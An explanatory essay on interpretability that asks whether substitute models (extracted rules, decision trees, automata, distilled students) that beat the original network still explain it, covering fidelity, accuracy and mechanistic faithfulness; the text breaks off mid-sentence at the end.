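# When a substitute model outperforms the original network: is it still an explanation of it?

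## Three ways to score a substitute

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how trained neural networks reach their answers. A network's method is spread over thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply read it off them. Researchers therefore often replace the network with something more readable, such as a list of rules, a formula, or a small selection of the network's own parts, then study the replacement and offer it as an account of the network. Sometimes the replacement does the network's job better than the network does, even though simplifying usually loses something. It is then no longer obvious what the replacement is an account of.

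Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a small, clear case of a substitute outperforming the original network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (addition modulo 113). They worked out from its weights that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. They wrote the final step as a weighted sum of five cosine waves, and this formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average penalty for error on pairs of numbers outside the training set fell roughly fivefold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

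The drop in the penalty fits two readings. The missing 5% may have been noise, in which case the formula is the network's method with the noise taken out. Or it may have been part of how the network works, in which case the formula is a tidier solution to the same problem.

### What a substitute is

In this section, the *original* is the network under study, and a *substitute* is whatever researchers put in place of it or one of its parts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) described the most familiar kind of substitute, a second model built to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. To build such a substitute, a researcher can run the original on many inputs and fit a decision tree or a linear equation to its answers instead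 of to the correct ones.

Other substitutes are made from the original network, mainly by *ablation*, which means removing a component, or fixing it at a neutral value, to see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers overwrite the component's activations (the numbers it passes on while the network processes an input) with reference values such as zero or an average, and let the rest of the computation run normally. If they ablate everything outside a chosen subset of components and the network still shows the behaviour being studied, that subset is a candidate *circuit* for the behaviour. Researchers can also replace a single layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged, as they do with transcoders.

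A short rule list is appealing as a substitute because a person can check it by hand, follow an input through it, and predict what it will do with a new case. But the person is checking only the substitute. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation drawn from one of the replacement models now used for language models primarily explains the replacement, and applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. "Faithful" can mean at least two things here, and neither is the same as being good at the task.

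### The three scores

*Task performance* measures how well a model's outputs match the correct answers, so a substitute's score doesn't depend on the original network.

*Fidelity* measures how often, or how closely, the substitute's outputs match the original's, whether or not the original is correct. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the standard definition for rule lists, which is the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify the same way. For models that output numbers or probabilities, researchers use graded measures such as squared error, correlation and KL divergence (explained below), all listed in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

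*Mechanistic faithfulness* is a matter of method: does the substitute reach its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original? Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains the worry with sorting algorithms. Many procedures put a list in order, they all return the same list, and they do quite different things along the way. There is no single agreed number for this third property. (The name is also a trap, because in circuit research "faithfulness" often means a ratio of output scores.)

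Intervention is the best available test. Šekrst and Geld discuss a well-known example in which researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In a substitute for the model, a feature for Texas was active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and replaced it with one for California, the original answered "Sacramento". This result is evidence that the substitute has the right intermediate steps, because a substitute with the wrong ones would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld think the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the feature the researchers manipulated still came from the substitute.

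A substitute can match a network closely but predict the true outcomes much less accurately than the network does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear equation to the network's predictions. All the scores are R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The equation matched the network at 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. Against the true costs, it scored only 0.67, below both the network (0.87) and an ordinary linear equation fitted directly to those costs (0.78). The network's advantage over a linear model came from the small part of its predictions that the copy missed.

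It is just as easy to build a substitute that has high fidelity but uses a different method. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this can happen even when fidelity is perfect. Suppose two input features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and the correct answer is 1 whenever that value is zero or more. The original uses only x₂, and the substitute uses only x₁. Both are always right, but they would disagree on an input where only one of the features was negative. This example is artificial, but such mismatches can also mislead people in practice. In a study with experts in law and criminal justice, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that left both out. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the explanation instead of the classifier itself.

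Rudin worries about the same mistake in the other direction. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a substitute could mimic COMPAS by way of race even if COMPAS itself used only the other two. (Rudin also holds that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, since it would then equal the original. As a claim about outputs, the construction with x₁ and x₂ refutes this. As a claim about the whole computation it is much more plausible.)

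Testing outputs more thoroughly only partly solves these problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several different circuits replicated the same behaviour. The post *How far can observation take us* examines a similar toy case, a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Several circuits inside it reached perfect accuracy, and many were not contained in one another. Adding noise to the inputs, or stretching them far beyond the training range, did not settle which circuit was right. In one version of the experiment, some circuits did better than the full network under noise.

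A substitute with the right method can also score lower than another substitute. Researchers already have reference accounts of the mechanisms behind some language model behaviours, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares candidate circuits with them. Some candidates scored higher on faithfulness, as circuit researchers define it, than the known mechanism, even though they reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour.

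### How much a better substitute must disagree

Task performance and fidelity are not fully independent, however. Suppose that the original answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly and the substitute answers 95. The substitute makes only five errors, so it can repeat at most five of the original's ten, which is half. It must get the others right, and every one of those is an input on which the two disagree. The overlap between them can still vary a good deal:

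| Inputs out of 100 | Greatest possible agreement | Least possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 85 |
| Only the original right | 0 | 5 |
| Only the substitute right | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 0 |
| **Same output** | **95** | **85** |

In the left column, the substitute copies all of the original's correct answers and half of its errors. In the right column, it corrects all ten of the original's errors and makes five new ones. The two models therefore disagree on between 5% and 15% of inputs.

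The general rule follows from a fact that Lakkaraju and Bastani prove on the way to a different result: disagreement behaves like a distance. If two models give different outputs on some input, any third model must differ from at least one of them there. So the disagreement between the first two is never more than the sum of their disagreements with the third. Now let the answer key play the part of one of the models. The original's error rate can be no larger than its disagreement with the substitute plus the substitute's error rate, and here that means 10% ≤ disagreement + 5%. Writing $a_N$ for the accuracy of the original network and $a_S$ for that of the substitute,

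$$\text{agreement} \le 1 - |a_S - a_N|.$$

Agreement is at most 1 minus the accuracy gap. The same reasoning gives the 15%, since disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived limits of this kind when they compared image classifiers with human viewers, and they add a correction for chance agreement that matters for reading any fidelity score. Two accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated. With accuracies of 90% and 95% and unrelated errors, both would be right on 85.5% of inputs and both wrong on 0.5%, so they would match on 86%. If there are only two possible answers, a substitute that had copied nothing would therefore be expected to reach a fidelity of 86% in the example above. Geirhos and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the largest excess over chance that is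 possible in general, which gives a score (Cohen's kappa) of 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for perfect overlap. The best substitute in the table scores (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this score can never be high for two classifiers with substantially different accuracies. Both papers count any two wrong answers as a match, but with more than two possible answers, two wrong ones may differ, which can only lower fidelity.

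A substitute can be far more accurate than the original network. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) took networks that had failed to learn modular addition, with only 0.40% of validation answers correct, and rebuilt them from wave patterns in their weights. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. By the rule above, they can agree with the originals on at most 4.6% of answers.

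More often the gap is small, and the rule then allows high fidelity. A substitute that is one percentage point more accurate than the original may still agree with it on 99% of inputs. Higher accuracy proves that the substitute sometimes disagrees with the original, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for how often, but it is weak evidence against the substitute as an account of the original's method. Zhou notes that when the original makes an error, a substitute loses accuracy if it copies the error and fidelity if it corrects it. A substitute with 100% fidelity would therefore be only as accurate as the original.

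### The same limit for loss

Accuracy is too coarse to show the modular-addition formula's improvement, which was in the *loss*. A network that chooses among several answers first computes a raw score for each one, called its *logit*. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. The *cross-entropy* loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over inputs. On a single input, the loss is 0 if the correct answer has probability 1, about 0.11 if it has probability 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

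If a model's top answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69. Nanda and colleagues tested on about 9,000 pairs of numbers, and a single wrong answer would have raised the average loss to nearly 8 × 10⁻⁵, hundreds of times what they report. The network and the formula must therefore both have answered every pair correctly, which means their accuracies are equal and their answers agree completely. They differ only in how much probability they assign to those answers. *How far can observation take us* similarly notes that two language models can share the most probable next word at every step and still assign very different probabilities.

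So the agreement bound has nothing to say about this case, and one needs its counterpart for probabilities. Let $p_N(y)$ be the probability that the original network gives to the correct answer $y$, and $p_S(y)$ the probability that the substitute gives to it. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

$$\text{Loss}(N) - \text{Loss}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_S(y) - \log p_N(y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs and their correct answers. The substitute wins when this is positive.

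Now change the task. Instead of taking $y$ from the answer key, draw it at random from the original's own predictions, so that an answer to which the original gives 80% comes up 80% of the time. The right-hand side becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p_N(y)\,\log\frac{p_S(y)}{p_N(y)}\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p_S)\big].$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when the answers come from another. It is never negative, because the logarithm of any number $t$ is at most $t - 1$, so the sum above is at most $\sum_y p_S(y) - \sum_y p_N(y)$, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a substitute can at best match the original at predicting the original's answers.

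For example, the original might give answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2 on some input, while the substitute gives them 0.95 and 0.05. If A is always correct, the original's loss is 0.22 and the substitute's is 0.05, so the substitute is better. If A is correct only 80% of the time, as the original predicts, the losses are 0.50 and 0.64. The substitute's extra confidence now raises its loss by 0.14, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

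A substitute can therefore have a lower task loss than the original only where the original's probabilities differ from the true ones, except by luck on a small test set. If the original's probabilities were the true ones, the correct answers would be random draws from its predictions, and the substitute could at best tie. In modular addition, each problem has one certain answer, so any probability the network assigns to wrong answers, however small, is a difference of this kind.

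Neither result explains why the original network makes errors. The errors may come from remnants of training that interfere with the network's main method, or they may be the best evidence of how that method works. For example, if the network relies on a shortcut that usually works, a substitute that corrects the errors removes the evidence of the shortcut.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a related inference, from a model to the part of the world it predicts. They separate three judgements: that the model's predictions match what happens, that the explanation matches the model, and that the model works the way the world does. They argue that even perfect success on the first two does not establish the third. A substitute that outperforms the original network invites a similar mistake, because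 its higher score reflects agreement with the correct answers, while its value as an explanation was supposed to depend on its match to the network. Zhou already distinguished rules meant to classify well from rules meant to show how a network works. With any such substitute, one has to ask whether it explains the network's outputs, the network's method, or only the task.

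## Rules that classified better than the networks they came from

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to understand a trained network often tried to turn it into a list of if-then rules. Zhou traces this work, known as rule extraction, to the end of the 1980s. He lists six studies, published between 1993 and 2003, in which the rules did better than their network on examples outside the training set. The earliest is one of the most useful because its method starts from the network's own weights and readers can see where the improvement occurs.

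### Rules read from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked on two DNA classification problems. The first was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, using 106 examples, half of them promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA that it cuts out, using 1,000 examples. Biologists already had rough rules for both problems, but the rules classified only 50% and 61% of the examples correctly. Towell and Shavlik built these rules into the wiring of a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the corrected rules.

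The extracted rules have the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, then ...". To find them, the method treats each unit of the network as a switch that turns on when the weights of its active incoming links add up to more than a threshold. Towell and Shavlik's earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example with seven links and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1. The method groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 or 1.1. It then drops any group that cannot affect the result. Here it drops the four small links, because all four plus one large link reach only 10.5, while two large links alone reach 12.2. The resulting rule is that the unit turns on if at least 2 of the 3 conditions on the large links hold.

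Real units are seldom this tidy, so the method also drops groups that aren't needed for any training example. These steps can shift the point at which a unit turns on, so the method then freezes the remaining weights and retrains the thresholds before writing out the rules.

Towell and Shavlik tested rules and networks on examples held back from training. On promoters, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. On splice junctions, the rules made fewer errors than the networks, but this difference was not statistically significant either. In a first round of tests, mentioned in the earlier paper, the rules had outperformed the networks on both problems with 99% confidence. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn chance features of its training examples. The rules' advantage shrank because the change made the networks more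 accurate and left the rules about as accurate as before.

This is decent evidence for their explanation that extraction removes overfitting. They found more evidence in a set of artificial problems with known answers, where they could test on all 432 possible examples. In all but one of the versions they plotted, the rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify all 432 correctly. Where the rules succeeded and the network failed, the network classified all its training examples correctly. Its errors on other examples came from chance patterns among low-weight links, and extraction had deleted those links.

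So the rules improved on the network by leaving out something that was in it, which made them less faithful to it. On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 93% of the time for splice junctions and 99% for promoters. When the network was right, the figures were 95% and 98%. When it was wrong, they were 31% and 10%, so the rules would have failed to predict most of its mistakes. The overall percentages are still high because the network was rarely wrong on these examples (the splice-junction figures imply an error rate of about 3%).

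Towell and Shavlik also retrain the rules' thresholds with the procedure that trained the network, which presumably means fitting them to the correct answers again. If so, part of the rules' accuracy comes from those answers and not from the network.

### A tree grown from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ignore the weights altogether. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle: it submits examples and records the answers. From these it grows a decision tree, which sorts each example through a series of tests until it arrives at a class. TREPAN relabels the training examples with the network's answers, right or wrong, and invents further examples when it needs them, so that it has at least 1,000 to go on before it chooses a test. At each step it extends the tree at the point $n$ with the largest value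 of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of examples that arrive at that point, and TREPAN estimates fidelity on those examples alone. In other words, the tree grows where it has the most disagreement left to remove. Because TREPAN needs only answers, it would work on any black box.

The table gives results for four two-class problems. The "ordinary tree" was trained on the correct answers using C4.5, a standard algorithm. The last column shows how often the network and the TREPAN tree would be expected to agree if their errors were unrelated, calculated from their accuracies.

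| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 71.9% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 84.4% |

All four TREPAN trees are less accurate than their networks. This would be expected, because TREPAN optimizes only for fidelity and never uses the correct answers, although simplification could still have removed some errors by luck. The fidelity scores are hard to compare directly because some agreement would occur by chance. For heart disease, 94.1% is far above chance, but for promoters, 85.7% is only about five points above the agreement expected between two unrelated models.

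Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, applied TREPAN to a network that predicted whether the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark would rise or fall the next day. The network was right on 61.6% of test days and the tree on 60.6%, with a fidelity of only about 80%. Chance agreement at those accuracies is about 52%, so the tree had copied a good deal, and this fidelity is stronger evidence of copying than a higher score that is close to chance agreement. Craven also found that trading on the tree's predictions would have produced gains and losses that closely followed the network's. He attributes the disagreements to the many network predictions that were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

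### Automata that outlast their networks

The largest improvements came from rules extracted from recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads, but it has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton that rejects any string with three 0s in a row only has to track how many consecutive 0s it has just read.

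Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell which strings of 0s and 1s belonged to a language defined by a ten-state automaton. To extract an automaton from a network, they divided the range of each unit into equal intervals, which cut the space of possible network states into boxes. They started the network in its initial state, fed it each symbol in turn, and treated every new box it entered as a new state of the automaton. When no new boxes appeared, they used a standard algorithm to merge redundant states. Different numbers of intervals gave different automata from the same network, and they picked the smallest one that classified every training string correctly.

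Omlin and Giles then tested the networks and the chosen automata on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Networks trained on 1,000 short strings misclassified 4.59% of the long ones, while the automata misclassified 0.02%. With only 300 training strings, the error rates were 25.89% for the networks and 12.39% for the automata. They attributed the networks' errors to instability, meaning that a network's state is more likely to drift from where it should be as the string gets longer. An automaton cannot drift, since it is always in exactly one of its states. The extraction removes the drift because it uses the first network state to enter a box in place of every later state that lands there.

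On long strings, such an automaton describes the network accurately except where the network makes errors. Its own error rate is 0.02%, so it can share at most about one in 200 of the network's mistakes. Omlin and Giles chose it from several automata that fitted the training strings. The others had an average error rate of 4.41% on the long strings, close to the networks' 4.59%. Some of them may have been closer to the network's behaviour, or they may just have made different mistakes. We can't tell from the published figures, because Omlin and Giles wanted to find the language and so reasonably scored every automaton against it, and none against its network.

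*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an even wider gap for the language that forbids three 0s in a row. After 40 rounds of training, the network was right on almost all test strings of up to 15 symbols, but on fewer than 1% of strings of 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it was right on all of them. (The table's caption calls these figures errors, but they make sense only as accuracies.) Nearly every random string of 200 symbols contains three 0s in a row, so the network must have been accepting almost everything.

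The automaton may be the rule the network had learned, minus a defect that shows up only on long strings, but its higher score alone can't establish this. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues extracted automata from two small networks that were perfect on short strings. The automata were wrong, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on the same strings, yet they still beat their networks on longer strings. This happened because a correct automaton would reject most long strings, and the faulty ones happened to reject most of them too.

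Wang and colleagues also address an older objection to the procedure, which they attribute to a 1994 paper by Kolen. Two network states in the same box can move apart later, so what the network does next may depend on differences that are lost when the states are grouped. The extracted machine then seems to have several possible next states where the network has only one. Wang and colleagues resolve such conflicts by keeping the most frequent transition and discarding the rest. They answer Kolen by showing that extraction usually works anyway. Over many random starting conditions, 75% of attempts gave a perfect automaton. "Perfect" here means that the automaton gets the language right, so the result shows that one can recover the language from the network but doesn't establish whether the network runs on those states.

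### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou started from a method he and two colleagues had published in 2003. With one setting it produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and with another, rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The standard framework for judging extracted rules didn't settle which to prefer, because its criteria included both fidelity and accuracy, along with comprehensibility and consistency between training runs.

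In symbols, if $h(x)$ is the correct answer to a case $x$ from the test set $X$, and $f_N(x)$ and $f_R(x)$ are the answers of the network and the rules, his two scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\big[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\big], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\big[f_R(x) \neq h(x)\big].$$

Suppose the rules were right on 95 of the first 100 test cases and agreed with the network on 93, and that they can be adjusted for one new case that the network gets wrong. If they copy the network's error, their fidelity rises slightly to 94/101, or 93.1%, and their accuracy drops to 95/101, or 94.1%. If they give the correct answer, their accuracy rises slightly to 96/101, or 95.05%, and their fidelity drops to 93/101, or 92.1%. No answer improves both, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It arises only where the network is wrong, so a very accurate network leaves few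 cases in which the two measures conflict, as the agreement bound also implies.

His solution is to separate two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a tool for producing an accurate model that people can read, and fidelity to the network doesn't matter. The aim of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand the network, regardless of how accurate the rules are. Omlin and Giles clearly had the first aim. Towell and Shavlik wanted their rules both to be accurate and to capture what the network had learned.

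Zhou goes further and says that when the aim is to understand the network, rules more accurate than the network are "not desirable", because they cannot show how it works. This follows if an explanation has to reproduce everything the network outputs, since more accurate rules must disagree with the network somewhere. That standard is right for some purposes. For example, a hospital that wants to know which patients a diagnostic network will misclassify gets no help from rules that classify those patients correctly.

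Zhou's reason, however, concerns how the network works, while his fidelity score compares only outputs. If the threshold of the earlier seven-link unit is lowered from 10.9 to 10.4, one large link and all four small ones, which add up to 10.5, are enough to turn it on. This happens for 3 of the 128 possible inputs. If the correct answer is "on" exactly when at least 2 of the 3 large links are active, the "2 of 3" rule is always right, the unit is wrong three times, and the rule's fidelity is 125/128, or 97.7%. A list of the unit's outputs for all 128 inputs would have a fidelity of 100%, but it would not show that some links matter far more than others. By Zhou's measure the list is the better explanation, yet most people trying to understand how the unit works would learn more from the rule.

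The rule omits the combined effect of the small links, and whether an explanation may omit such things is a separate question. But Zhou's verdict, as stated, is too strong. Neither higher accuracy nor perfect fidelity settles whether the rules describe the network's method correctly, so other evidence is needed. There is some for the M-of-N rules, because everything in them except the retrained thresholds derives from the network's weights, but there is none for a TREPAN tree, however high its fidelity.

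### Agents that learn from reward

Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* applies the dilemma to agents, systems that act in an environment and learn from rewards. Bewley agrees with Zhou's division and says that if the aim is to understand the agent, a readable substitute that performs better is an "actively bad result", because it may hide the agent's limitations.

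Both scores are harder to define for agents. There is usually no answer key that gives the correct action in each situation, so researchers have to replace accuracy with the total reward a substitute collects when it acts by itself. Two agents can collect the same reward by behaving quite differently. Fidelity depends on the situations in which it is measured. A substitute that takes one different action ends up in a slightly different situation, where it may differ again, and it and the original can drift into separate parts of the environment. Agreement may therefore be much higher in the situations the original meets than in those the substitute meets. Bewley thinks either measure can be reasonable, depending on the question, but objects when researchers train a substitute for one score and judge it by another.

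His examples show how much the scores can differ, although no substitute beats its original in either example. In a Mario game, a tree trained to copy an agent levelled off at about 30% less reward than the agent, and doubling the tree's size did not help. In a driving task, the largest trees matched the original's actions more than 99.9% of the time on test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even at 99.9%, a tree differs from the original about once in a thousand decisions, and one different action may be enough to put the car in an unfamiliar situation.

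Craven's thesis describes an early contrasting case, in which he used TREPAN on a network that had learned from rewards to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with just four tests chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. That is well below 99.9%, but most of the disagreements occurred where the network's estimated values for stopping and continuing were about equal, so by those estimates the tree's different choices would have done little harm. Craven measured agreement only in situations that the network had reached, so his results don't show where the lifts would have gone under the tree's control.

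## Distilled networks that beat their teachers

Craven and Shavlik's trees learned from a network's answers and were slightly less accurate than the network. In *distillation*, researchers use much the same method to train a second neural network, the *student*, from the original, the *teacher*. A student is usually no easier to read than its teacher, so it explains little by itself, but it is a useful test case. A rule list may disagree with a network because the list is too small to copy it. Size can't explain the disagreement when the student has the same architecture as its teacher (the same layers, connected in the same way), because the student would be a perfect copy if it had the teacher's weights.

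The usual method goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, and not just from its top answer. Researchers often soften these probabilities first by dividing each logit $z_k$ by a number $\tau$, the *temperature*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a teacher is given a photo of a cat and outputs logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for lorry. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, they are 57%, 27% and 16%, which gives the student a much clearer signal that the photo looks more like a dog than a lorry. The correct label, "cat", doesn't contain this information. The student can also be trained to match both the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels.

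### Students the same size as their teachers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave each student the same architecture as its teacher. Their main test was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the percentage of test images each network got wrong. For the last column, they kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes.

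| Size of network (parameters) | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and correct labels | Student, shuffled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 |

Every student beat its teacher, including those trained without correct labels. Shuffling destroys the information about which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely, yet the students still improved by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Part of the gain therefore can't come from that information. I would not read much into the smaller differences between columns.

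For the smallest network, a second student trained the same way from a different random start had an error of 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first.

The result also varies between tasks. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two language-model students beat their teachers on a standard collection of text, lowering perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) from 80.05 to 76.97 and from 71.87 to 68.56. These two students needed the correct next words as well as the teacher's outputs.

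The students beat their teachers by only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100, so under the agreement bound they could still have given the same answers as their teachers on about 99% of images.

### How closely students copy

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, directly measured how closely students agree with their teachers. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities alone, so that correct labels could not affect the result. They then recorded how often student and teacher had the same top answer on test examples, and the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. Since two accurate networks agree on many examples anyway, they also trained a control student in the same way on the outputs of an unrelated teacher.

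Distillation produced a close copy of the teacher on an easy problem, classifying handwritten digits. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 digits, and it classified about 85% of test digits correctly. A student trained on enough of the teacher's outputs gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test digits, and was no more accurate.

On CIFAR-100, a student with the same architecture as its 56-layer teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data. They also tried an *ensemble* as the teacher, averaging the probabilities of five networks. The best of many training variations reached 86% agreement. Control students that had not learned from the ensemble often agreed with it almost as much as those that had, so much of the agreement probably arose because all the networks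 had learned the same task.

In their film-review experiment, the networks had to decide whether a review was positive or negative. A single teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and its student on 80.4%. They agreed on 86.5%, so they disagreed on 13.5%, far more than the one-point gap in accuracy requires. With two possible answers, exactly one network is right whenever they differ, so the student must have corrected the teacher on about 7.25% of reviews and made new errors on about 6.25%. The student is hard to describe as the teacher with its mistakes removed, because it repeated about two-thirds of those mistakes and made nearly as many new ones as it corrected.

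Students copy badly less because of their size than because they often don't match their teachers even on the training images. The single-teacher students had the same architecture as their teachers, and doubling the depth of an ensemble's student raised test agreement by only two or three points. In one experiment, a 20-layer student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through them. After 5,000 passes, far more than researchers normally use, agreement reached 83.3%.

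A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, but training found it only from nearby. Stanton and colleagues started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the student reached a different solution and disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights barely changed test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start. So even when the training objective rewards only copying, the student can learn a different solution to the task that scores better than the teacher's.

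### When closer copying helps

With a single teacher on CIFAR-100, the extra synthetic images made the student agree more with the teacher but lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, the same images raised both agreement and accuracy. The ensemble was much more accurate than a student would have been on its own, so the student had more to gain from copying it.

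Even with ensembles, the student that matched its teacher more closely was not always more accurate. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half. They then trained some students on the teachers' outputs for that half and others on the teachers' outputs for the other half. The students trained on images the teachers had not seen agreed more with their teachers on test images but were less accurate.

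*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between copying and accuracy when students have little data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a network trained on the correct labels got 35.4% of test images right, and one trained on a teacher's outputs got about 61%. Across several amounts of data, the students that gained most tended to have the largest increase in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. These gains are over a network trained on labels, not over the teacher, so they don't conflict with the earlier result. A student with few examples is much less accurate than its teacher and can improve a lot by copying it.

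Both effects appear in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of networks, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. But on the sprays where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

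The link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its accuracy looks weaker for language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that distillation usually improved their scores. On most of the tasks where they measured agreement, it did not correlate reliably with accuracy. On one set of arithmetic problems the correlation was −0.63, so students that agreed less with their teachers tended to do better. Size may explain part of this, since agreement fell as students got larger, and larger models tend to be better at arithmetic anyway.

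Larger students also copy fewer errors in *weak-to-strong* training, where a small model supervises a larger one that has already learned a good deal from other data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to imitate them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) connects a student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) writes the relation as

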